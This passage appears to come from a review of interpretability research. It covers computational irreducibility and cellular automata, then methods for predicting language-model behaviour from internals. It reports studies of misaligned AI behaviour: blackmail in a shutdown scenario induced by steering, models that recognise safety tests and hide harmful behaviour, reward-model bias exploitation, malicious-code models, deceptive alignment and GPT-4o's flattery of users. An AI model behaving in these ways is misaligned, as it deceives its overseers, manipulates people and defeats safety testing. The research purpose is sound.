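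Unlike biologists, researchers who study language models can record every activation, repeat a run exactly and change any value. This makes a description easier to find and test, but not shorter. People also designed only the architecture and the training, not the finished weights. Potts concedes that current approaches may not deliver the insights researchers need, but is optimistic that others will. Biologists have learned a lot about complicated systems, which is encouraging, but they still don't have a complete description of even one animal.

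## Asking whether a complete description would allow prediction

Even with a description of a language model that was faithful, complete and short enough to read, researchers might be unable to predict what the model will do any faster than by running it. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome much faster than by working through every step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced this idea in the 1980s, and some AI safety researchers have since argued that it severely limits what interpretability can offer. How much it matters depends on whether someone wants to predict a model's next token, the end of a long piece of work or only some broad feature of its behaviour.

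### Two rules of eight bits

The clearest examples are cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, a cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours one step earlier. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so a list of eight new colours, one bit each, describes the rule completely. Wolfram numbered the 256 possible rules by reading each rule's eight bits as a binary number.

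| Three cells above (1 is black) | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In symbols, with $x_i$ for a cell and $x'_i$ for the same cell one step later, the rules are

$$\text{Rule 90: } x'_i = x_{i-1} \oplus x_{i+1}, \qquad \text{Rule 30: } x'_i = x_{i-1} \oplus (x_i \vee x_{i+1}),$$

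where $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two is black" and $\vee$ means "at least one is". Both descriptions are exact, leave nothing out and fit on one line.

Started from a single black cell, rule 90 draws a regular pattern of nested triangles, and there is a shortcut to any part of it. Each black cell passes its colour down to the left and down to the right, and two blacks that arrive at the same cell cancel out. A cell is therefore black exactly when an odd number of paths lead to it from the first cell. A path of $t$ steps, $k$ of them to the right, ends $2k - t$ places to the right of the start, and the number of such paths is the binomial coefficient

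$$\binom{t}{k} = \frac{t!}{k!\,(t-k)!}.$$

We can tell whether this number is odd without calculating it, using a theorem by the nineteenth-century mathematician Édouard Lucas. The number is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of $k$ has a 1 in the same place in the binary form of $t$. For $t = 5$ (101 in binary), the number is odd when $k = 1$ (001), where it equals 5, and even when $k = 2$ (010), where it equals 10. To find a cell in row one million by running the rule, a computer would fill in about a trillion cells, whereas Lucas's test compares two numbers of at most 20 binary digits.

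Rule 30 also starts with a single black cell, but most of the resulting pattern looks random. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the column directly below the first cell. Does the column ever settle into a repeating pattern? Do black and white occur equally often in the long run? Does finding the $n$th cell always take work at least proportional to $n$? Running the rule to reach that cell takes work proportional to $n^2$, because one has to fill in the rows above. The first billion cells don't settle into a repeating pattern, and 50.0025% of them are black. Wolfram also tried to train neural networks to predict the column, without success.

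In October 2026, the *Rule 30* page on Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, an independent website about unsolved problems, still listed all three questions as open. The latest progress came in September, when Condrey (2026) proved in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that the column can't end up staying one colour forever. Nobody has ruled out that it ends up alternating between black and white.

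Parts of rule 30's pattern do have shortcuts. The colours eventually repeat along any line parallel to an edge of the pattern. For lines on one side, Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, gives formulas that use Lucas's test, as rule 90's shortcut does. The eighth line needs only three such tests. This doesn't help with the centre column, because its $n$th cell lies on roughly the $n$th line from either edge. Each row therefore needs a new formula, and Nersissian proved that the lines' periods grow without limit. Someone also has to find each formula before using it. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) treats the computation needed to find a formula separately from the computation needed to use it, and does not prove a minimum amount of computation for a cell in the centre column.

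The two lists of eight bits don't show which rule has the shortcut. Wolfram points out that rule 30 amounts to adding the three cells and the product of two of them, then checking whether the result is odd. Without the product, it would be rule 150, which has a fast formula, so this one nonlinear term seems to explain the difference.

Rule 30 therefore has a short, faithful and complete description, but as far as anyone knows, people can't use it to predict the centre column without doing most of the computation needed to run the rule. The program that could recreate AlphaZero by repeating its training is a similar case. A description can meet every requirement discussed so far and still be a poor tool for prediction.

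### Making the idea exact

In 1985, Wolfram originally defined a process as computationally irreducible if the only way to know step $n$ is to go through all the steps before it. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, found this too strict. One could compute the photographic negative of every row of rule 30 and swap the colours back at the end. This skips all the actual rows except the last, but it saves no work, so it shouldn't count as a shortcut. A definition also has to cover every $n$ at once, because for any single $n$ there is a fast program that prints the answer.

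Zwirn and Delahaye treat a process as a function $f$, where $f(n)$ is the state after $n$ steps. Take the fastest machine that writes out $f(1), f(2), \dots, f(n)$ in order, and call its running time $T(n)$. Another machine approximates this one if it writes out results $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n$, and a short further computation can turn each $r_i$ into $f(i)$. "Short" means a time of order

$$\frac{T(n)}{n},$$

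which is the average time that the first machine spends on one step. The function is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes $f(n)$ does so by going through such an approximation and then converting the last result. The photographic negatives are an approximation in this sense. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that if $f$ is irreducible, no machine can compute $f(n)$ faster than the machine that writes out every step.

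It is very hard to show that a particular process meets this definition, because one has to rule out every possible shortcut. Zwirn (2023) acknowledged in *Explaining Emergence* that no one had yet shown this even for rule 110, one of the standard examples. Irreducibility may also depend on how one represents the problem, as it seemed to in work by Reisinger and co-authors cited in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013).

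Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, offers a weaker guarantee. Neary and Woods proved in 2006 that predicting rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length, and P-complete problems are the ones in P that seem hardest to speed up by using many processors at once. If someone could predict $t$ steps of rule 110 in a number of parallel rounds that grew only like a power of $\log t$, a similar speed-up would exist for every problem in P, which complexity theorists don't expect. The result doesn't rule out smaller speed-ups, and it concerns arbitrary starting rows, so some particular rows may be easy to predict.

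Wolfram expects irreducibility to be very common because of his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can do equally sophisticated computations. *Book Review*, an assessment of Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science*, found it unclear why this principle should give more insight into the difficulty of problems than the standard techniques of complexity theory. So for most systems that people care about, irreducibility is plausible but not established.

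### A single forward pass

Irreducibility is a minor obstacle to predicting one token. It concerns how the amount of computation grows with the number of steps, and a forward pass has the same number of layers however long the text is. Even if there is no faster way to predict the result of a pass than to run it, running it usually takes a fraction of a second, so someone who wants to know which token a model makes most likely after a given text can run the model.

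The fixed number of layers also limits what a pass can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2022 that circuits of fixed depth can simulate a transformer's forward pass if the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. These circuits can get wider as the input grows, but not deeper, and their gates can check whether most of their inputs are 1. The problems they can solve form a class called TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as complexity theorists expect, no single pass can solve a P-complete problem for inputs of every length. A model then couldn't predict rule 110 over arbitrarily many steps without writing out intermediate results.

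People who want to understand a model usually care about its behaviour across many texts. They may want to know how often it makes a certain mistake, or whether any prompt of some kind leads to a harmful answer. These questions are hard to answer because there are so many texts, and irreducibility is no reason to think that shortcuts across many texts don't exist. The compact accuracy proofs for small networks and ARC's estimates for random networks both replace many runs with one shorter calculation, even though each run was already easy to compute.

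### Long generations

A language model generates text with one forward pass per token, and each pass takes the text so far as input. The text therefore serves as memory, which lets the model carry out more sequential steps than a single pass allows. A transformer could write out one row of rule 110, use it to write the next, and continue for as long as necessary.

In 2023, Feng and co-authors proved that a transformer of fixed depth can't evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations without writing out the steps as the problems get longer, unless the model's size grows faster than any power of the problem's length. This result assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. They also proved, without that assumption, that a transformer of constant size can solve the same problems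 by writing out intermediate steps.

Also in 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much power the intermediate steps add. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, they add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can, for example, track which of a fixed number of states a system is in while reading an arbitrarily long list of changes. If it can grow as any power of the length, a slightly generalised transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. Their construction makes the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, using about one token for each of the machine's steps.

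This means that some transformers provably have no large shortcut, whereas for rule 30 this has not been proved. A universal Turing machine can run any program it receives as input. Zwirn and Delahaye explain why nobody can speed up such a machine by much more than a factor of $(\log n)^2$. If anyone could, every program would run faster by nearly the same factor, and for some problems a theorem rules that out. If a transformer imitates a universal machine and the prompt contains the program, no method can find the last token for every prompt in far fewer steps than the program takes to run. This holds even for someone who knows what every weight is for, and it doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about complexity classes.

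It is less clear whether trained language models behave like this. The theorems show that somebody could choose such weights, but not that training finds them. They also let the text grow without limit, whereas any real model can take in only a limited amount. Much of what a model writes may be far easier to predict than the output of a program chosen to be difficult. Still, people increasingly use language models for work that requires many dependent steps, such as running a long calculation or repairing a large program, and there is little reason to expect a general shortcut for that kind of work.

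Small errors in a description also build up over a long generation. If a description predicts the right token 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of reproducing a thousand-token answer exactly is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. Exact reproduction is too strict a test for most purposes, because many differently worded answers would mean the same thing. But one wrong token can also change the content of the rest of the answer.

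An agent also responds to web pages, test results and messages from other people. Even a perfect account of the model leaves these out, so it can't determine what the agent will do. The problem is missing information rather than irreducibility, and more computing power wouldn't fix it. With a record of everything the agent received and of the random choices made in picking its tokens, someone could predict its behaviour by running a second copy of the model. If the model's computation were irreducible, that prediction would still be possible, but it would take about as much computation as the original run.

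### An argument against detailed interpretability

In 2022, AI safety researchers debated an argument that irreducibility makes detailed interpretability a poor basis for safety. The argument is that training produces large neural networks much as evolution produces organisms, so ecology and neuroscience may be better guides to them than engineering. Ecologists can often explain afterwards why an invasive species spread, but they rarely predict it, partly because they can't list in advance all the features of an environment that will matter. An advanced AI acting in the world would plausibly be just as irreducible, meaning that the most efficient way to predict what it will do in some environment is to run it in exactly that environment, not to study its internals. On this view, people can still make limited predictions from simple models, such as those of game theory, and take simple precautions,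 such as restricting what the system can do.

The argument's main example of failure was the Human Brain Project, a European programme that cost over a billion dollars and fell far short of its aim of simulating a brain. Irreducibility doesn't explain this failure well. A process is irreducible if there is no quicker way to predict it than to simulate it, so irreducibility doesn't prevent simulation. The researchers struggled to build an accurate simulation. People who study a language model already have a perfect simulation of it, because they have the model itself.

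Critics replied that researchers seldom need detailed predictions. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without doing much of the same computation, but a person who could see that it searches ahead and favours winning positions would correctly predict that it beats most opponents. Similarly, a researcher might discover a part of a model that checks whether the model is being tested, and find that changing the result of that check makes the model behave quite differently. The critic who proposed this example called it unrealistically optimistic, but irreducibility doesn't rule it out.

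Another critic thought the argument proved too much, because it would also apply to people. Human brains are extremely complicated, yet people constantly predict one another's behaviour from their goals, habits and knowledge. The argument's proponent agreed, but answered that the real difficulty is identifying someone's intentions from the brain alone. This weaker claim doesn't follow from irreducibility. If a system's goals summarise its behaviour well, irreducibility doesn't determine whether those goals are easier to find by watching the system or by looking inside it.

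Running the system is also a poor substitute for interpretability in the case that worries safety researchers most, a model that behaves well only until it has a real opportunity to do harm. Such a model would pass every test that didn't seem to offer that opportunity, and a test that really did offer it would be dangerous.

The argument is strongest when it concerns new environments, because a signal that accompanies deception in every situation researchers have tested may not do so in others. But behavioural tests have the same weakness, since researchers can't test a model in an environment that doesn't exist yet. One critic added that almost every science apart from fundamental physics has to extrapolate without guarantees, and that chemists do it far more successfully than ecologists. Predictability is a matter of degree, so researchers have to find out by trying whether language models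 are more like chemicals or ecosystems.

### Wolfram on machine learning

In 2024, Wolfram argued in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that trained networks typically rely on irreducible processes. His evidence comes from much simpler systems that he could draw in full. In one, each cell of a grid follows one of two cellular automaton rules, and training determines which. Training changes one cell's rule at random and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. In one task, the pattern grown from a single black cell had to die out after exactly 50 steps.

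The procedure succeeded, and different runs found different solutions. Most looked like tangled patterns that happened to last 50 steps. Wolfram could construct a tidy solution by hand, with the second rule in a single well-chosen place, but training usually failed to find it. Similarly, for grids that compute simple logical functions, the versions Wolfram designed to be understandable were larger than the ones training found, which had no visible structure.

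Wolfram concludes that machine learning picks out complicated processes that happen to do what is wanted, rather than building structured mechanisms, and that we shouldn't expect a general account of these processes in human terms. He also thinks that forcing a system to be understandable would prevent it from using irreducible computation, and would probably remove much of its success.

The experiments are good evidence that training can succeed without producing a readable mechanism. They are weaker evidence that the results are irreducible, which Wolfram doesn't prove. A tangled picture may have a simple explanation that nobody has thought of yet. The weights of the modular-addition network, for example, are tables of numbers to anyone who doesn't think to look for sines and cosines. A process of 50 steps is also quick to run, so a lack of shortcuts can't be the main reason it is hard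 to understand. We seem to lack a short explanation of why the pattern dies after 50 steps and not 49.

Wolfram adds, however, that any irreducible process contains "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that make some of its features predictable. For example, the pressure of a gas follows a simple law even though nobody can track its molecules. But the predictable features may not be the interesting ones. The loss of a large network often falls along a smooth curve during training, yet the curve reveals little about how the network processes information.

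### Predictable behaviour on a larger scale

Two physicists, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, searched for such regularities in cellular automata in 2004. They used coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with a simpler one that tracks only large-scale quantities. They divided the row into blocks of $N$ cells, translated each block into a single coarse cell, and looked for a new rule that the coarse cells follow by themselves. If $F$ is one step of the original rule, $\pi$ the translation and $G$ the coarse rule, they required that for every row $x$

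$$\pi\big(F^{N}(x)\big) = G\big(\pi(x)\big).$$

Causal abstraction places essentially this condition on an explanation of a neural network. Translating the network's states into the explanation's terms before the computation must give the same result as translating them afterwards. A high-level algorithm that passes the tests of causal abstraction is therefore a kind of coarse-graining.

Rule 146 is a case one can check by hand. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if all three cells above it are black, or if only the left or only the right one is. From a random starting row it produces an irregular pattern. The cells can be grouped into blocks of three, with a block counted as black only if all three of its cells are. Three adjacent black cells can come only from five black cells in the row above, since every other combination leaves at least one of the three white. Those five can come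 only from seven, and the seven only from nine. The nine cells are the block and its two neighbours, so after three steps a block is black exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black before.

The results of this coarse rule can be predicted without running it. After $n$ coarse steps, a block is black exactly when all $2n+1$ blocks centred on it were black at the start. This formula is always correct but not very informative. If the starting colours are random, large black areas are rare and soon disappear, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the irregular patterns that make up the rest of the picture.

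Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse rules for 240 of the 256 simplest automata. These included rule 110, which is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation given the right starting row. So even a universal system can have some large-scale features that follow a simple law. Rule 30 was among the 16 automata for which they found no coarse rule, and they didn't know whether larger blocks would have worked.

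A language model's coarse features might include the language it is writing in, the topic, or whether it is following its instructions. Some of these probably follow rules that hold almost regardless of the exact words. For example, a model writing in French usually continues in French. Other coarse features depend on details. One early token in a long piece of reasoning may decide whether the final answer is yes or no. A developer could also train a model to behave differently whenever a certain password appears, and a description that ignored individual words would then be accurate only until the password appeared. Researchers need experiments to find out how much they can predict from such partial knowledge.

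### Claims about every future step

If a process is irreducible, no general method can find the details of a long run in much less time than the run itself takes. But many safety questions are about whether a system will ever do some particular thing, not about the details of a run. We can't tell from irreducibility alone whether those questions can be answered.

Condrey's theorem is encouraging because it suggests that understanding one feature of a mechanism very well may be enough to prove that something never happens. The theorem covers every row that rule 30 produces from any starting pattern with a finite number of black cells, even though nobody knows a quick way to find a distant cell of the centre column. For the centre to stay white forever, there would have to be infinitely many black cells to its left, and a finite pattern doesn't have them. The argument depends on the "at least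 one" in rule 30, and it fails for rule 90. If rule 90 starts with a white cell between two black ones, the pattern stays symmetrical, so the centre's two neighbours always cancel and the centre stays white forever.

Sometimes no such proof is available. Zwirn notes that in the Game of Life, an automaton on a two-dimensional grid, no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. The same problem arises for any system that can run arbitrary programs, including a transformer that imitates a universal Turing machine and can write without limit. So no single method can answer every question of this kind about every model. Researchers may still find a proof for a particular model and question, especially if developers designed the model to allow one.

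Irreducibility also doesn't prevent anyone from monitoring a process as it runs. Even if nobody can predict what an agent will do at its ten-thousandth step, a monitor can examine the model's activations at every step and interrupt the agent before it acts. The monitor only has to recognise what the model is about to do, using activations the model has already computed.

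## Testing what partial knowledge predicts

Even without a complete description, knowing something about a model's internals might help people forecast what it will do. To test this, a researcher uses internal evidence to make forecasts about inputs that played no part in finding that evidence, and compares them with the best forecasts anyone could make from the model's outputs alone. If $L_{\text{out}}$ is the average loss of the forecasts from outputs, and $L_{\text{both}}$ is the average loss of forecasts that also use the internal evidence, then the evidence is worth

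$$L_{\text{out}} - L_{\text{both}}.$$

Testing on new inputs helps catch explanations that only fit the examples a researcher started from. The comparison shows whether an explanation predicts anything that wasn't already obvious. For example, someone who finds a feature for French and predicts that the model will keep writing in French could have predicted that from the text so far. Internal evidence should be most useful when outputs are misleading. Barez and colleagues note that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, isn't robust against deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to have the aims its developers wanted.

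The best-known experiments cover only part of this test. Researchers predict an internal quantity or the result of an intervention, usually without making a competing prediction from the model's outputs.

### From a label to an activation

A feature's label predicts where the feature will be active. If the label is "city names", the feature should be active on "Tokyo" in a text that wasn't used to write the label. In 2023, Bills and co-authors at OpenAI automated the testing of such predictions. GPT-4 read texts on which a neuron in GPT-2 XL was active and wrote a label for the neuron. Then GPT-4 used only the label to guess how active the neuron would be on each token of other texts, and the researchers compared these guesses with the neuron's actual activations.

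Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used a similar score for sparse autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B. The score of a label $E$ is the average over texts $x$ of

$$\mathrm{corr}_t\big(a(x,t),\ \hat a(x,t,E)\big),$$

where $a(x,t)$ is the feature's real activation on token $t$ and $\hat a(x,t,E)$ is the value that a separate simulator model predicts from the label. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one unrelated to the real values scores 0. Existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of features, averaged 0.433. Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of the variation that a forecast accounts for, which here is about 19%. The simulator may be to blame for some of the shortfall, since a good label is no use to a model that misreads it.

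In the study by Tigges and colleagues, descriptions of neurons did much better at distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random text, which is an easier task than predicting a value for every token. Even a description with a perfect score would predict only when a feature is active, not what the model does as a result.

### Which feature changes the answer

Researchers often steer a model by raising or lowering the activity of a feature. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal notes from Anthropic, found that a feature's label is a poor guide to what steering it will do. They asked a model what colour grass is. Two features in similar layers were active on the same token of the question, and both seemed from the usual evidence to be about green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

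To tell such features apart in advance, Goel and colleagues looked at the later features that each one feeds. A transcoder gives the strength of each connection directly from the weights. They weighted these strengths by how often the two features are active together in ordinary text, because a strong connection has no effect in practice if the features never occur together. The feature that had no effect on the answer fed features for hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for colours. The other fed features for colour names, including one that promotes the word "green".

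This suggested a new experiment. If the first feature is about hex codes, suppressing it should affect the model's answer when someone asks for the hex value of green. The answer did change, from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The researchers had used the connections to choose the prompt, so this was a real prediction, though only one.

They then put together ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group looked alike by the usual evidence, but only one of them changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely. If the right feature came $r$th out of $n$, the score was

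$$\frac{r-1}{n-1},$$

so 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same texts, and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| The same texts, and the later features it feeds | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, a score of 0.355 would put the right feature at position 2.4 on average, compared with 2.8 from the texts alone and 3 from guessing. The texts, which are the usual evidence, were therefore barely better than guessing, and the connections helped modestly. The test was deliberately hard, because the candidates looked alike. It was also small, with only ten groups. Claude ranked each group several times with the features in different orders, but repeated rankings don't make the sample larger. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the work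 as preliminary.

### The Jacobian lens

Other methods try to read what a model has computed but not put into its output. The oldest of these, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last. It works well in late layers but poorly in earlier ones, because the remaining layers change how the model represents information.

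Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how a tiny change in each coordinate of the stream at layer $\ell$ would change each coordinate at the final layer. The lens uses an average of these tables:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

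The average runs over a thousand prompts, every token position $t$, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $\mathrm{norm}$ is the usual rescaling. The formula gives a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make more likely, now or later in the text. Averaging matters because a matrix from one prompt would mix this general tendency with effects specific to that prompt. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, gives the logit lens.

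The tuned lens, an earlier correction, also uses one matrix per layer, but each matrix is trained to match the model's final predictions. The Anthropic researchers found that it tends to show the final answer too early, which makes it less useful for seeing intermediate steps.

In one demonstration, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out $3^2 - 2$. Midway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed words about arithmetic, then "nine" and then "seven" in successively later layers. The output contained only the copied sentence. Anyone who had seen the instruction could have guessed those numbers, so this case tests whether the lens is accurate more than it shows what new information the lens provides.

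The interventions are better evidence that the lens finds something the model uses. The researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the lens direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's five most likely outputs 88% of the time.

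Some of this success follows by definition, since the lens is designed to find directions that affect the output. To check for this, the researchers also derived a direction for each concept without the lens, using the model's activations when it was asked to talk about the concept. They split each direction into a part that 16 lens directions could express and a remainder. The lens part carried only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it worked 59% of the time. Swapping the remainder at the same strength worked 5% of the time, and this effect vanished when they stopped the swap from altering the lens directions in later layers.

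The lens can also reveal an intermediate step towards an answer. In a question about an animal's legs, replacing "ant" with "spider" inside the model changed the answer from 6 to 8. The answer was a number, so a general tendency to output "spider" can't explain the change.

The Jacobian lens paper also reports a less obvious prediction. If a model's reasoning uses concepts that it might later put into words, then training it on what to write when interrupted should change its behaviour when it is not interrupted. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. It then behaved better in the same situations without the interruption, although it had not been trained directly on that behaviour. Deleting the newly acquired concepts from the activations removed most of the improvement, which supports the researchers' account over the alternative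 that general exposure to ethical language caused it.

The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, apart from some experimental extensions, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. The combinations of lens directions that the researchers studied never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations.

Later versions aim to reduce the noise. The R-lens calculates the Jacobians with a different rule for passing influence backwards through the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which adopts that rule and also handles token positions that corrupt the average. It groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the groups with poor readings. The result is still one matrix per layer. In their tests, the J++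 lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

### Training models to explain activations

Researchers can also ask a model what it was computing, but its answer may be unrelated to its activations. *Predictive Concept Decoders*, a paper from the research lab Transluce, quotes an assistant that was asked for something surprising it had been thinking about and replied that it had just been following instructions.

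Li and colleagues instead trained models on answers they could check by experiment. Their explainer models learned to describe what activates a feature. They also learned to predict what happens when a researcher patches an activation from one text into another, such as from a sentence about Rome into one about Paris, and whether removing part of the prompt, such as a hint, would change the answer. For questions about features, the explainer receives the feature's direction as if it were a word in its input.

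The table gives label scores for explanations of Llama-3.1-8B. The explainers were trained only on SAE features, so whole activations and differences between the activations on two texts are new kinds of input for them.

| Source of the explanation | New SAE features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.451 | 0.497 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.446 | 0.493 | 0.324 |
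| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.452 | 0.338 | 0.206 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.406 | 0.211 | 0.123 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 0.337 | 0.389 | 0.185 |
| Existing Neuronpedia label | 0.433 | – | – |

The three Llama explainers did slightly better than the existing labels on new SAE features, even though they had been trained on such labels. Qwen3-8B did slightly worse. All four did clearly better than copying the label of the most similar feature, so they had not just memorised their training examples. Li and colleagues found that an explainer needed only 0.8% of the training data to match this copying.

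Li and colleagues argue that a model has "privileged access" to its own computation and can explain it better than another model can. Their results fit this, but much of what looks like self-knowledge may come from the explaining model and the explained model having similar internal formats. Llama-3-8B, a different model from the same family, explained Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B explained itself. Models from outside the family, or of another size, need a learned translation between the two sets of activations, and their scores depend heavily on its quality. When the researchers trained this translation separately beforehand, the 70B model's score on whole activations rose from 0.126 to 0.338.

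Other projects train without labels. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) uses one language model to turn an activation into text and another to turn the text back into an activation. If the text leaves out too much, the activation is hard to rebuild. But the second model might use information in the text that a human reader would miss or interpret differently, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that people understand the text correctly.

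*Predictive Concept Decoders* comes closest to the forecasting test. It assumes that a system which can interpret a model's activations should be able to predict what the model does next, so it uses the model's observed behaviour both to train the system and to score it. The system is also meant to trace each answer back to readable features, so that a person can check the grounds for a prediction as well as the prediction itself.

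### Looking for the cause of a mistake

Internal evidence has helped people investigate mistakes they had already noticed. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes a demonstration in which a language model claimed that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The demonstrators looked at what was most active while the model processed the question, particularly on the word "bigger". Some of the strongest activations had labels about the 11 September attacks, dates or Bible verses. As a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the demonstrators suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly.

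The output showed the error but not its cause, and a repair based on the proposed cause worked. A stricter test would have used the proposed cause to predict new errors. If it is right, the model should make more mistakes with pairs of numbers that could be dates than with pairs such as 9.9 and 9.61.

Anthropic has used similar evidence to study blackmail. In a standard test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation that looked much alike, but only one fed later features about acting on desperation, while the rest fed features about discussing it. Raising the activity of that one feature made the model resort to blackmail, and raising the others did not, so the connections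 had correctly indicated which feature would have this effect. But steering a model in this way can push it into states it would never otherwise reach, so the result doesn't show that the feature leads to blackmail in ordinary use.

The J-lens audits are closer to the cases where outputs mislead. The Anthropic researchers found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens during safety tests, although the model's output gave no sign that it had recognised a test. When they deleted these concepts, the model could behave harmfully in ways the ordinary test had not revealed. A tester who saw only the outputs would have predicted good behaviour. Deleting part of an activation can disturb a model in other ways, so a careful version of the experiment would also delete unrelated concepts of the same strength and check whether behaviour worsens as much.

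The researchers also applied the lens to two models trained to misbehave. It showed "reward" and "bias" in one that catered to the known biases of the models used to score it, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code. Words like these are useful leads, but they help most when an investigator already has some idea of what is wrong, since "bias" alone could suggest many different faults.

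### Where internal evidence added little

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared SAE features with a much simpler tool, the linear probe, at recognising harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe adds up the coordinates of an activation $h$ with learned weights, and the SAE version adds up a few feature activations $z_i$ instead:

$$p(h) = w \cdot h + b, \qquad q(h) = \sum_{i \in S} v_i z_i + b'.$$

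Both learn from requests that people have already marked as harmful or harmless. The team found that the ordinary probe, $p$, did well even on unfamiliar kinds of request. A single SAE feature was a poor detector, and combinations of features that worked on familiar requests did worse than the probe on new ones. If SAE features are the concepts the model really uses, we might expect $q$ to do better than $p$ on unfamiliar requests, because $p$ can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

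This is a serious result against SAEs, because it tests them on a practical task against an alternative that takes little compute. The probe also reads the model's activations, so the result doesn't count against internal evidence in general. It also doesn't test the main remaining reason for having SAEs, which is to suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe needs a question and labelled examples first. The disappointing result still influenced the team. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering during that year.

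Research on editing facts found a different kind of failure, in which locating a fact in a model did not predict where an edit would work best. To find where a model stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, researchers corrupt the words "Space Needle" with noise, so that the model no longer answers "Seattle", and then restore its original activations one location at a time. Locations where restoring brings back the right answer seem to hold the fact. In 2023, Hase and co-authors tested the natural prediction that these are also the best places to change it. For many facts, they compared how strongly the method pointed to a layer with how well an edit to that layer worked. The two were almost unrelated, and edits often succeeded in layers where the method had not placed the fact.

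The layers share one residual stream, so an edit in one layer can add something that outweighs what another layer contributes. A location that information passes through can therefore be the wrong place to intervene. Choosing components only by their effect on the answer had mostly not helped with editing, but Guo and co-authors had more success in 2024 when they located the mechanism that looks facts up. Their edits held up better when they reworded the questions, and the models were slower to relearn what had been removed.

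Potts gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users extravagantly. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI found the causes by informal analysis and fixed them by changing the later stages of training and the model's instructions. As far as the public knows, interpretability did not help detect or fix the problem. Writing in August 2025, Potts hoped that interpretability would eventually help with safety but still had no success story to cite.

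In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, the interpretability company Goodfire draws the opposite lesson from the same incident. OpenAI had tested the update before release, but the problem became apparent only when users complained. In Goodfire's view, testing outputs had left OpenAI with little idea of what the update was changing inside the model.

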